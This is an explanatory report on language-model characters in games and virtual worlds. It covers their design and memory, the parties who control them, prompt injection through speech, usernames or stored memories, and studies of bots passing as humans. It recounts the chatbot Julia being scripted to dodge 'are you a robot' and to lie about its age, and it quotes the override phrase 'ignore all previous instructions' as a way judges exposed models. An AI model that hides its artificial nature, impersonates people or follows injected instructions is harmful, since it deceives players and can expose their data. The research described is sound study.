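# Chatbots and non-player characters in virtual worlds: deception, manipulation, profiling and security

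## What conversational characters are and how they work

A conversational character is a figure in a game or virtual world whose speech comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. A player speaks or types to the character and hears an answer that no writer wrote in advance. The character may be a shopkeeper, a quest giver, a tutor in a training simulation or a teammate in a shooting game. Studios showed prototypes in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 players could talk with such characters in two large online games, Fortnite and PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS.

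Older game characters could also lie to players or sell them things, but only in lines that somebody had written and somebody else could check. A character that can answer anything can mislead a player about itself, adapt its arguments to the listener, draw out personal details, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. Which of these can happen in a given game, and who could cause it, depends mostly on how the system's parts are connected and who controls them.

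### Worlds, avatars and the figures nobody plays

A virtual world is a persistent, shared, computer-generated place that people enter through an avatar, a figure they control. Many people see it on a flat screen. Others wear a headset, which often adds motion sensors and sometimes eye tracking, according to *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality*, a review of 62 studies (Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner, 2025). The stream of data that a game or headset records about its user is called telemetry. One of the best-known virtual worlds is Second Life, where people socialise and explore. The company that runs a virtual world and controls its data is called the operator. The operators of Fortnite and Roblox also provide building tools, which outside creators, from hobbyists to studios, use to make their own places, called islands in Fortnite.

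A non-player character, or NPC, is a figure that no player controls. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant, the game master, speaks for all the innkeepers and monsters. Video games put scripts in the game master's place. At first an NPC delivered a fixed monologue; later came dialogue trees, in which the player picks a line from a list and each line leads to a written reply. A tester with enough patience can read every sentence a scripted NPC will ever produce. Nobody can do that for a conversational character. (There is an odd case in between: some online games have had employees play NPCs live, so that a real person stood behind a figure that looked like part of the scenery.)

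A bot posing as a player can run on the same software as other conversational characters, but it takes a slot that the other participants expect a person to fill, and its avatar looks like anyone else's. Players of PUBG, published by the South Korean company KRAFTON, meet the AI teammate PUBG Ally in a mode that carries its name, so they know it is a bot. Seong Jun-sik, who heads KRAFTON's research on AI for games, told reporters in July 2026 that developers were keeping a wide range of uses open, from filling in when players are short to matching human skill (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*). He said that players dislike bots that play too well, and that the aim was a humanlike character people would want as a partner. His remarks don't suggest a plan to hide what Ally is, but the same character, with no change to its code, would become a bot posing as a player if a company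 put it in an unmarked slot in an ordinary match.

In a companion app, the user talks with a persona on a phone or computer, with no shared virtual world for either to move around or act in. The relationship itself is the product. *Chatbots integrated in the metaverse* (Yan and Fan, 2025) cites a useful category, the "persistent companion", which designers build for a long relationship, with a humanlike manner and considerable personalisation. Game characters are starting to gain the long memory that such companions depend on, so this distinction is blurring too.

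### One exchange at the city gate

Epic Games, the company that runs Fortnite, announced a character tool in *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), which gives the example of a player who wants to enter a tournament. The player has to reach a certain level and then convince an NPC that they are worthy. If the player succeeds, the city gates open. To see how such a character works, suppose the NPC is a guard and the player says, "Let me in. I've won ten duels this week, and my brother is already inside."

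Epic Games' *Designing a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* lists voice chat as a requirement for talking to a character, so players must speak into a microphone rather than type. A voice gives some hint of age, accent and mood, and an open microphone also picks up other sounds in the room. Before anything in the game changes, the recording already contains much of what the exchange can reveal about the player, so it matters a great deal where that recording goes.

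Conversational characters can process a player's speech in two ways. In PUBG Ally, a separate speech recognition program converts the sound to text on the player's own computer. NVIDIA's *PUBG Ally AI Teammate Beta Available Now* identifies the program as Parakeet, an NVIDIA speech-to-text model. The later stages work from the transcript, which omits tone and hesitation. Fortnite instead sends the audio to language models that Epic Games hosts itself, which process it and write the reply. A model that takes in sound directly could in principle respond to how the player speaks as well as to the words. Epic says that it does not store the audio or train models on it, and that it keeps a text log of a conversation only when a player reports the character.

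Software adds other text around the player's words before sending them to the language model. The most important addition is the persona prompt, a set of written instructions, never shown to the player, that describes who the character is, what it knows and how it should behave. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* advises creators to divide the prompt into sections, such as identity, origin, motivations, dialogue and gameplay, to keep descriptions short, to repeat essential facts and to add catchphrases as samples of tone. A prompt can also set limits, such as ten words per reply. The sample personas include a barista on a mission to shut down a competitor and Mr. Buttons, a mysterious cosmic entity that tries to convince players to press a button. Persuasion was therefore among the intended uses from the start, though players are unlikely to object to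 it in a game about pressing a button.

Creators can add and remove text in the persona prompt while the game runs, using Verse, Fortnite's programming language, and players have no way of telling what the prompt contains. Creators can include a player's statistics or news from elsewhere on the island, and Epic's documentation also suggests a personality shift or "corrupted knowledge" as a plot twist. For example, they might add to the guard's prompt that the player has won two duels, so that the guard could challenge the player's false claim to have won ten. They might also add that the player has failed at the gate four times and is getting impatient.

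In this approach, the creator's code connects the character to the game state (the engine's record of what is happening in the match) by adding facts to the prompt. In PUBG Ally, the language model retrieves those facts by calling tools. In an interview published by NVIDIA, Hyunseung Kim, KRAFTON's research lead for the project, and Yujeong Son, its project manager, describe observation tools that report on Ally's own condition, the teammate, nearby items or the fighting around them. Each tool returns plain text, such as "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine." The developers trained the model to use only these results as facts about the current match, and to call the tools again instead of relying on results from a few turns earlier.

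That design should reduce invented facts, because a statement about the number of bullets comes from a value in the game engine. Kim and Son give no error rate, so how well it works in practice is unknown. It also covers only the match, since no tool can return the facts behind what Ally says about itself or what the player has said about life outside the game.

The language model then receives the persona, the game state, some memories (selected as discussed below) and the player's sentence. It produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's size affects what the character can do. KRAFTON's developers first tried models in the cloud, but the delay was too long for live squad talk. They settled on a model with two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and compressed it to fit alongside the game on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.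 They also kept the stable part of the prompt identical from turn to turn so that the computer could reuse earlier calculations and process only what was new.

A model that small knows little about the world at large, so the team restricted Ally to a single map, a single mode and a fixed list of items. They then put an exact description of this closed world into the prompt of a larger "teacher" model and trained the small one to reproduce the teacher's answers, a technique known as distillation. As a result, Ally has knowledge of PUBG built in and also looks up details in a curated dictionary. The built-in knowledge goes out of date. According to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*, the June version might not properly understand equipment added to the game after May.

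Safety filters check the model's replies before they reach the player. Epic Games added such filters to keep replies within its rules for developers. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, for example, the character points to professional help. At this step the operator can override what the creator wrote. A speech synthesiser then reads the approved text aloud. Fortnite uses a model from ElevenLabs, a company that makes artificial voices, and Ally uses one that KRAFTON developed. Creators can also add facial animation and set rules for interruptions. Speech, facial animation and interruption rules make the impression that somebody is there much stronger, without changing the content of the reply.

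The last step is action. Alongside the spoken sentence, the model produces a structured output, a value in a format the creator has fixed in advance, such as "entry: granted" or "entry: refused". Ordinary program code reads the value and opens the gate or leaves it shut. The guard can promise the player a horse, but the model can't provide one if the creator connected only the gate. In PUBG Ally, the language model likewise passes its decisions to a behavior tree, a conventional branching program that handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions. Kim and Son compare the two layers to fast and slow thinking in people. The split lets a teammate duck without waiting for the language model to finish a sentence.

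A game event can also start the sequence, so Ally can begin talking when enemies appear. Epic's examples include a commentator who announces the winner of a match, and a system that takes the player's performance as input and adjusts the difficulty without any conversation.

### How a character remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It seems to remember because other software stores text and puts it back into the prompt. Prompt space is limited and long prompts take longer to process, so the software has to choose which stored text to include each time.

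The method that many later descriptions start from dates from 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agents*. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each with a growing list of observations in plain English, and gave every stored memory a retrieval score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it falls with time. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the software stores the memory, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The software turns both into embeddings, long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts mean similar things, and calculates the cosine of the angle between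 them. Because the three quantities run on different scales, Park and colleagues rescaled each one so that the lowest value among the memories became 0 and the highest became 1. They then added the three with equal weight and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

Suppose the guard at the gate has this kind of memory, with three entries about our player. The player comes back and says, "My brother phoned last night." The table gives made-up but realistic raw values, with the stretched values in brackets.

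| Stored memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player bought bread | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| The player fights with a bow | 48 | 0.786 (0.67) | 3 (0.25) | 0.22 (0.20) | 1.12 |
| The player's brother is in hospital | 200 | 0.367 (0.00) | 9 (1.00) | 0.70 (1.00) | 2.00 |

The oldest memory ranks first by a wide margin. If there is room for only one, the model will receive the memory that the brother is in hospital, and the guard will probably ask how he is, which most players would find thoughtful.

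If the player then asks, "What should I bring to the tournament?", recency and importance stay the same, but relevance changes to, say, 0.10 for the bread, 0.70 for the bow and 0.16 for the brother. The scores become 1.00, 1.92 and 1.10. The bow ranks first, as it should, but the brother still ranks above the bread, although he has almost nothing to do with the question. Because its importance score is high, an intimate disclosure stays near the top of the ranking whatever the subject.

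The developer also chooses the weights. If importance counts three times, the bow scores 2.42 and the brother 3.10, so a question about equipment brings up the hospital. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so what a character mentions once is more likely to come up again. In Park and colleagues' system, the model periodically drew general conclusions from recent memories and stored these "reflections" with the observations. Applied to a player, that step would turn a few scattered remarks into a lasting judgement, such as that the player is lonely, which would then be scored for inclusion in the prompt like any other memory.

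PUBG Ally's memory is organised in a more orderly way. Within a match, it keeps the player's recent speech and the latest events. Across matches, Kim and Son told NVIDIA, it keeps a profile with the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots and any personal details the player has shared, along with placements and notable moments from earlier matches. One tester asked Ally to look out for a particular rifle, the Beryl, and in the following matches Ally searched for it unasked. Another mentioned a name once, and Ally used it in the next match. These are anecdotes chosen by the developers, who say such moments made testers treat Ally as an ongoing teammate, which explains why a studio would build this kind of memory.

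In Fortnite, by contrast, a character's session ends with the round, so the guard can refer to what happened ten minutes ago but loses it all before the next game. A player who is told only that both characters "remember" therefore learns very little about either.

### Characters already in use

Darth Vader was the first of these characters to reach a mass audience. In May 2025 Epic put a version of the Star Wars villain into Fortnite that answered when players spoke to it, and the company announced in Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025) that creators would get the underlying technology. The voice was an artificial copy of the late actor James Earl Jones's, made with his family's permission, according to 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026). The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected that the copy took work from performers who had voiced Vader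 in other games. Players also soon got the character to swear. Epic produced Vader entirely by itself, from prompt to filter, but the tool that followed split that work between the company and anyone who builds an island.

That tool, which Epic named "conversations", became available for experiments on 16 April 2026, but creators could not publish anything made with it until 30 July. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) had announced that date two weeks earlier, and Epic Games' help page *What are LLM-powered characters?* now describes the characters as available. Islands with conversational characters can therefore reach ordinary players, subject to Epic's rules and parental controls. The characters respond only in English.

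The models behind the characters changed in the same year. In April, players' audio went through Google's cloud to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. By late November, Epic Games was running language models itself and using ElevenLabs' V4 Turbo for the voices, so players' speech no longer went through Google. A persona that a creator wrote and tested in spring may therefore be running on a different model by winter. Because two models can respond differently to the same prompt, the creator has to talk to the character again to check that it still behaves as intended.

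Epic has also begun to supply ready-made personalities. On 16 July it gave 36 Fortnite characters set voices and personas, based on recordings by professional actors who had agreed to this use. Creators can rewrite most of them, but 17 are locked, including the banana Peely and the fish Fishstick. A locked character will have the same voice and basic temperament on every island, regardless of who created the island.

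KRAFTON calls Ally a "co-playable character", meaning one that plays alongside the user rather than just standing in place and delivering lines. The company showed a version in Seoul on 30 October 2025 and announced tests for early 2026. The public beta began on 17 June 2026 and lasted about two weeks. Games MEA's *KRAFTON unveils PUBG Ally Duo beta with AI teammate* reported that each player teamed up with a character called Ella on the Sanhok map and could ask her by voice to move, share items or discuss tactics.

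Before that, the company needed examples of people playing with such a partner, and hardly any existed. Its chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, described the solution in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. KRAFTON rented whole internet cafes, recruited more than a thousand players and had them play about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, improving the software as it went. The team had written a formula for a good teammate, a weighted sum of measurements of dialogue and action. The testers' rankings differed greatly from its predictions, so the developers adjusted the weights until the formula matched what players valued.

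This is sensible product development, but it also means that the developers tuned the character to be liked, and players may like a teammate that is neither accurate nor discreet. KRAFTON required users to accept a separate notice before playing and stated that Ally does not learn or develop by itself in real time. That statement applies to the model, whose parameters stay fixed during play, but the profile in memory still grows with each match.

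Roblox, which has over 80 million daily users according to Yan and Fan, lets creators connect chatbots through the programming interfaces of Google or OpenAI. Creators, as well as the operator, can therefore influence which company's model answers the player.

### Who controls what

Four parties could misuse a character of this kind, and each has its hands on different parts.

The operator has the most control. It chooses the language model and the filters, decides what to log and for how long, and can change any of this for every island at once. It also controls how players can tell that a character is artificial. Fortnite's default interface, for example, marks persona-based NPCs and shows when a conversation is under way. If an operator wanted to profile its users or favour its own products in conversation, no creator could stop it and few would notice. Suppliers such as ElevenLabs are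 grouped with the operator here, since the operator selects them and players have no dealings with them.

A creator controls the story, including the persona prompt, the facts that code feeds into it during play, the structured outputs and everything in the surroundings that gives the character's words their meaning. Creators on Fortnite also run shops. Epic Games' *44.00 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* (2026), dated 5 December, describes ready-made templates with discounts and live countdowns, and a way for creators to compare their rate of converting visitors into buyers with that of top islands in the same genre. Fortnite creators do not control the filter or the underlying model. Epic has promised them analytics on how players engage with conversations, which would show less than a transcript.

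An outside attacker has no legitimate role in the system and has to get in through something it reads or stores. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. This input is most obviously speech, but it could be any text that ends up in the prompt, such as a user name or a stored memory. The damage depends on what the character can do or access. A hijacked guard who can open a gate is a nuisance, but one with access to a player's profile or purchases would be a serious problem. Attackers may also bypass the character and break into wherever its memories are stored, though they will find less there if the system deletes conversations. Ally's models run on the player's own machine, so there is no central stream of live speech to intercept, but the player can tamper with them more easily.

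Other players control only an avatar and a voice, but they can still stand next to a character and coax it into saying something nasty to the next visitor. If the character shares its memory among players, they can feed it a false story about a rival. They can also pretend to be an NPC themselves. The Ally beta prevented most of this by switching off voice chat between players, which left Ella, as tbreak observed, as the only one there to talk to.

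## Taking a program for a person

Players in the PUBG Ally beta knew that Ella was a program because KRAFTON had told them. Deception about identity occurs when an operator, creator or attacker intentionally gives someone a false belief about who or what controls a figure. The program may pass as an unspecified human, such as an anonymous opponent in a match, or as a particular one, such as the player's brother. Impersonating the brother is harder because the player knows how he talks. People also take programs for human when nobody set out to fool them, and the mistake may still upset someone who has spent two weeks courting a chatbot.

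### Julia, the hockey fan

The chatbot Julia began visiting MUDs (multi-user dungeons) in January 1990. In these text-based virtual worlds, players read descriptions of rooms and type what they say and do, so an avatar consists of a name and a few lines of text. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) is a case study of Julia from the MIT Media Laboratory. Foner found the program a helpful guide. It gave directions from room to room, carried messages between players who were online at different times, and passed on gossip. To do this, it kept records of the people it came across. When Foner asked about a player called Leira, it replied with her description of herself, her email address, the time it had first seen her and something she had once said.

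Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, which, according to Foner, connected to each world just as a human player would. It searched each sentence for certain strings of characters and picked a reply that Mauldin had written for that kind of sentence. When nothing suitable matched, it often talked about ice hockey. Foner's *A peek at Julia's implementation* reprints code that Julia shared with a sister program. Mauldin anticipated questions and remarks such as "are you a robot" with two dozen patterns in this code, all of which lead to a random choice among evasive answers he had written.

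Mauldin also entered Julia in a competition based on the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell machines from people. One year a judge asked Julia's age and it replied "1 year and 10 months", which suggested that it was a program. Mauldin then added a "contest mode" that changed the age Julia gave from 2 years and 6 months to 21 years and 6 months. Julia also gave evasive answers to players in MUDs, who, unlike the contest judges, had not agreed to play a game about deception.

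In July 1992 a player spent 13 days trying to seduce the chatbot Julia. Foner's *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* reprints part of Mauldin's log, which calls the man Barry. By the sixth day Barry was asking how Julia answered so fast. He asked repeatedly, and once Julia replied that it had PMS, which he accepted as a reason to leave it alone. The next day Julia asked whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, and he said he guessed she was real. Later that day he gave up and called Julia fake, but the day after, having noticed that it repeated itself, he asked other players whether it was "for real". Foner was unsure whether to say that Julia had passed a Turing test or that Barry had failed one.

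Lara's mistake is more informative because she had no romantic hopes to cloud her judgement. When Foner interviewed her, she had known Julia for a few days and took her for a hockey fan with poor social skills. She was puzzled that Julia had never heard of the Stanley Cup, the sport's best-known trophy, but thought she might be joking. She had also wondered whether Julia had a disability, and had started to avoid her. After the interview, which may itself have made her suspicious, Lara talked to Julia again and worked out within about ten minutes that she was a program. The first clue was the repeated questions. Lara then tried slang, which Julia kept asking her to rephrase.

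Lara had noticed most of Julia's defects from the start but had attributed them to the person she thought Julia was. A program can pass for a person if it talks no worse than some people do.

Experienced players had a way to spot programs without talking to them. Each MUD could list who was connected, for how long, and how long each had been idle. After a server crash, programs that retried every few seconds usually got back in first, so they gathered at the longest-connected end of the list, which players called the "bot spot". A name that had been there for almost four days without ever being idle for more than a few seconds was probably a program. But on one such list, Foner found a human friend in the bot spot, because the friend's software had automatically reconnected him ten seconds before a real bot got in.

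Later in the decade, a group at AT&T Labs put a program called Cobot into LambdaMOO, one of the oldest such worlds. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) describes it as a social statistician. It sat in a public room, counted who hugged, poked or spoke to whom, and told players which others behaved like them. It generally gave people information only about themselves, in a whisper, whereas Julia would give out a third party's email address. For small talk, it picked sentences with matching words from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto and the script of *Planet of the Apes*. Most replies were non sequiturs, but players seemed to forget those and remember the ones that made sense. One guest admitted, "I thought it was a person once." Cobot's makers had not tried very hard to create that impression and talked openly in the room about having built it.

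### Turing tests with language models

Experiments can show how often people make this mistake, which anecdotes from MUDs can't, although the result depends a good deal on the set-up. In the simpler version, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported that judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of such games, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

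The stricter version of the Turing test has three parties. The judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and must choose the person, so a program indistinguishable from a human would win half the games. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants, then 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 more people. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt describing a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

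| System | Persona prompt | Length of game | Games in which the judge chose the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

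The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success. It is a far more capable version of Mauldin's contest mode: the same software with different instructions about who to be. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Anyone who can write a persona prompt, which on Fortnite means any creator with access to the tool, therefore controls much of what decides whether a character passes. (Fortnite marks its persona-based characters by default, so passing there would also require players to miss the label.)

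A program can seem human more often than humans do because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a tired student who answers in three words. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done just as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

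Finnish judges produced a similar result to English and American ones. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has far less training text and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. They had the model write its own persona prompt and told it to match the length of the human's answer. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Their score, right verdicts minus wrong ones, all divided by the total, was 1/36, or 0.03, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so Finnish judges in general could still have a modest ability to spot the model.

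All of these judges knew that one partner was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. A player in the middle of a match is busy with the game and usually has no reason for suspicion, which should make it easier for a program to pass as human. On the other hand, the longest of Jones and Bergen's games lasted 15 minutes, while guilds and friendships in virtual worlds go on for months. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Cameron Jones concluded that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

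### Voices and bodies

Text is the easiest medium in which a program can pass for a person, because it carries no voice, face or movement. In a shooting game, a bot may never need to say anything, but it has to move and aim like a person. A basic difficulty, according to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), is that game AI usually takes in information differently from a human player. For example, a bot can read an opponent's exact position from the game engine, so it may turn towards someone it could not have seen.

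The BotPrize, a contest in the game Unreal Tournament 2004, tested such bots by having judges play against them and mark each opponent as human or bot. In 2012, judges marked two bots as human slightly more than half the time, and the human players scored lower on average. This makes the bots' victory less impressive, because judges who mistook most of the real people for bots were not very good at judging how humanlike a player was.

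Machines pass as human less easily in speech than in text. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in short conversations, many of them with one of nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked 397 listeners to judge whether one of the speakers was a machine. Depending on the system, listeners took it for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. What the systems said was close to human level, but their delivery revealed that they were machines. The rhythm was too regular, the stress was too weak or fell on the wrong words, and there were few fillers or breaths.

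The listeners heard recordings in which the researchers had evened out the pauses, so they could not question the speaker or notice a slow reply. Newer synthetic voices do not clearly sound as human as real speakers. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the same line from two speakers and chose the one that sounded more human. They chose a commercial synthetic voice over an actor in 19% of trials, where a perfect imitation would get about 50%. A bot that has to speak is therefore currently easier to detect than one that types. Gunfire and compressed game audio might hide some of the voice's flaws, but neither study tested that.

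A virtual body adds gaze, gesture and timing. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposed a nonverbal Turing test for virtual bodies, in which a judge interacts with a virtual character for one minute and decides whether a person is operating it. According to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, the judge's prior belief may matter as much as the body's behavior. In their study, 24 people in headsets asked a virtual woman five set questions. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully told the participant whether a human or a computer was in control. In two of the four interviews, control then switched without notice after the second answer.

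Afterwards, participants' ratings of how human the control had felt depended mainly on how the interview had begun. The switch made no significant difference, even when participants watched a recording and knew that a switch was possible. One participant suggested that believing a human was in control had made the pauses look like thinking, much as Lara had taken Julia's repetitions for poor social skills.

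The experiment gave people few clues, however, because the "computer" played recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the live figure, using the same scripts. A language model might have made more obvious mistakes. The announcement also always matched the first behaviour people saw, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, the finding matters for worlds where employees sometimes play NPCs live. A company could have a person greet each newcomer and then hand the figure over to a model, and many players might never revise their first impression.

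### Copies of real people

A program needs data about a particular person to pass as them, though a little can be enough to start. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, built a text game in which three to five schoolchildren chat with an equal number of AI doubles of themselves. Each child first enters a name, a school grade, a favourite animal, a hobby and a fun fact. After each new message, the model determines whether the double should respond, drafts a plain answer, and then rewrites it in the style of the child's own messages. After 100 seconds the children vote on whom to throw out.

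The children became more accurate with practice, even though the researchers gave the doubles more personal information on the second day. They relied less on the wording of messages and more on what they knew about one another. This is encouraging, but the doubles ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and classmates share a lot that no form would cover.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave their program much more information. The lead author supplied an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of chats, his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. For each reply, software retrieved the 50 most relevant excerpts from the chats and added them to the prompt with the other material. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, needed no further training. The judges were 20 of the lead author's friends and colleagues, who had known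 him for between 2 and 13 years. They knew that somebody would be imitating him but not that it might be a program.

In ten rounds the judge had to choose between the program and another friend who was impersonating the author, and picked the program seven times. In another twenty rounds the judges chose between the program and the author himself, and picked the author thirteen times. With so few rounds, both results are compatible with guessing. If every judge had guessed at random, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur in about a third of such experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in about a quarter. When asked directly at the end, six of the twenty judges said they had suspected an AI.

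Close friends are the most demanding judges, but the rules of the game made the test easier for the program. They limited the conversation to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so that judges couldn't simply ask what they had given the author for his birthday. A suspicious friend in a virtual world can ask that. A fraudster would also rarely have the autobiography the author wrote or the personality test he completed, though a stolen message archive would still reveal a good deal.

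Neither experiment involved a voice or a face, but the technology for a more complete imitation exists. Fortnite's Darth Vader spoke in an artificial version of James Earl Jones's voice, and Zhang and colleagues cite the Dittos project, which designed stand-ins for virtual meetings that look and sound like a given person and know some of what that person knows. Vader deceived nobody about who was speaking, and a stand-in need not deceive anyone if the other people in the meeting know about it.

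Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who worked on early augmented reality, has warned of an "evil twin", an avatar controlled by a criminal that has the appearance, voice and mannerisms of someone the victim trusts. The avatar could also imitate a public figure, as with the virtual Osama bin Laden that US analysts imagined in 2008. The experiments with copied writing styles make these forecasts more plausible, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts such a fraud in a virtual world or how often it succeeds.

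### Which of Julia's cues still work

The speed of replies bothered Barry most, but in text it is now a very weak cue because a programmer can add a delay. Jones and Bergen made their models wait longer for longer messages. Wellyanto and colleagues' program waited at least ten seconds and then typed at 40 words a minute, and none of the six judges who suspected an AI mentioned its timing. In virtual reality the cue has partly reversed. Thirteen of Zhang and colleagues' 24 participants took an unexplained pause before an answer as a sign of a computer, while only three were suspicious of an immediate or very fluent reply.

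Slang has also become a misleading sign of a human. Julia couldn't follow it, but the persona prompts in the recent experiments include instructions to use it. In 23 of Segersven and Henttonen's question rounds, a judge named colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human. The judge was right in only 2 of those rounds and wrong in 15, which is much worse than chance. In the other 6, the judge was too unsure for the researchers to count a decision.

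Repetition is still somewhat useful for recognizing a program. Six of the author's friends noticed it in the program that imitated him, even though its prompt forbade repeated messages. One greeting came up three times in the same format. The program also overused his emojis and did not argue back when a friend insulted it. The model dates from 2024, however, and a newer one may repeat itself less.

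Language models have given judges a new way to identify programs. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway. It is less clear that general familiarity with AI helps. Familiarity made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's text games, but among Li and colleagues' listeners, the most experienced group was right 78.8% of the time and the least experienced 64.2%.

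The bot was spotted from evidence outside the conversation, and making a bot better at conversation does not hide that evidence. A character that is online day and night and never idle still looks suspicious. However, a bot's owner can make it log off to "sleep", and a person with the right software can look like a bot, as Foner's friend did. The virtual world's operator has far more of this evidence than any player and can choose whether to share it.

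A player called Robyn, who already knew that Julia was a program, talked with it for two or three hours. About half the people Robyn met in that time told her that Julia was a program.

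## Trusting a character known to be artificial

Some players missed Julia when it was offline, although they knew it was a program. Players can still have reasons to listen to a character they know is artificial. Ella, for example, may well be right that there is a rifle in the next building. Her voice and timing can also trigger social habits that people rarely examine, and some people speak more freely when they think no human is listening. Experiments can measure how much influence a character keeps once people know it is artificial, but it helps to first separate several qualities that are often called "realism".

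### Looking real, seeming alive and being believed

Visual realism is how closely a figure looks like a person, and behavioural realism is how closely it acts like one. A photorealistic shopkeeper who stands frozen behind the counter has visual realism but little behavioural realism. In a fire drill simulation, plain grey pegs may queue, hesitate and jam a doorway as a real crowd does, but the engineer watching them does not feel that anyone is there or believe that the pegs think.

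Presence is the feeling of being in the virtual place, and it doesn't require any characters. For example, someone in a headset may refuse to step off a crudely drawn cliff. Social presence is the feeling of being there with someone. Believability is how far a character seems to have a mind and life of its own. A smuggler in a text-only adventure can be believable if his grudges and ambitions make sense from one chapter to the next, even if the player doubts everything he says. Credibility is how far people accept what they are told. A line of text that reads "24/30 bullets" is highly credible, though it has no face or mind.

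Credibility also has to be measured with care, because people may rate one character as the most trustworthy but follow another. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of computerised health programs, describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students received the opinions of up to four invented participants, presented either in a text box, next to a stick figure or with a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the opinions in the text box. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, which combined 25 studies of on-screen characters, similarly found that adding a face or body to an interface affected what people reported more than what they did.

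### Two theories of influence

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people respond socially to computers, television and new media much as they do to other people. They thought this was true of everyone, and wrote that "thinking will not make it go away". They gave an evolutionary explanation, that for most of human history anything that offered praise or took turns in a conversation was alive, so people developed quick reactions to such cues without checking their source. On this view, someone can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings. Researchers call the theory Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA.

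People who are polite to a computer do not seem to be directing that politeness at its programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all their participants the same session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The groups responded differently, which they should not have done if everyone had been thinking of a programmer.

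In the founding experiment for CASA ("computers are social actors"), published in 1994, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave it an average of 5.6 and the second 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both groups. She suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new.

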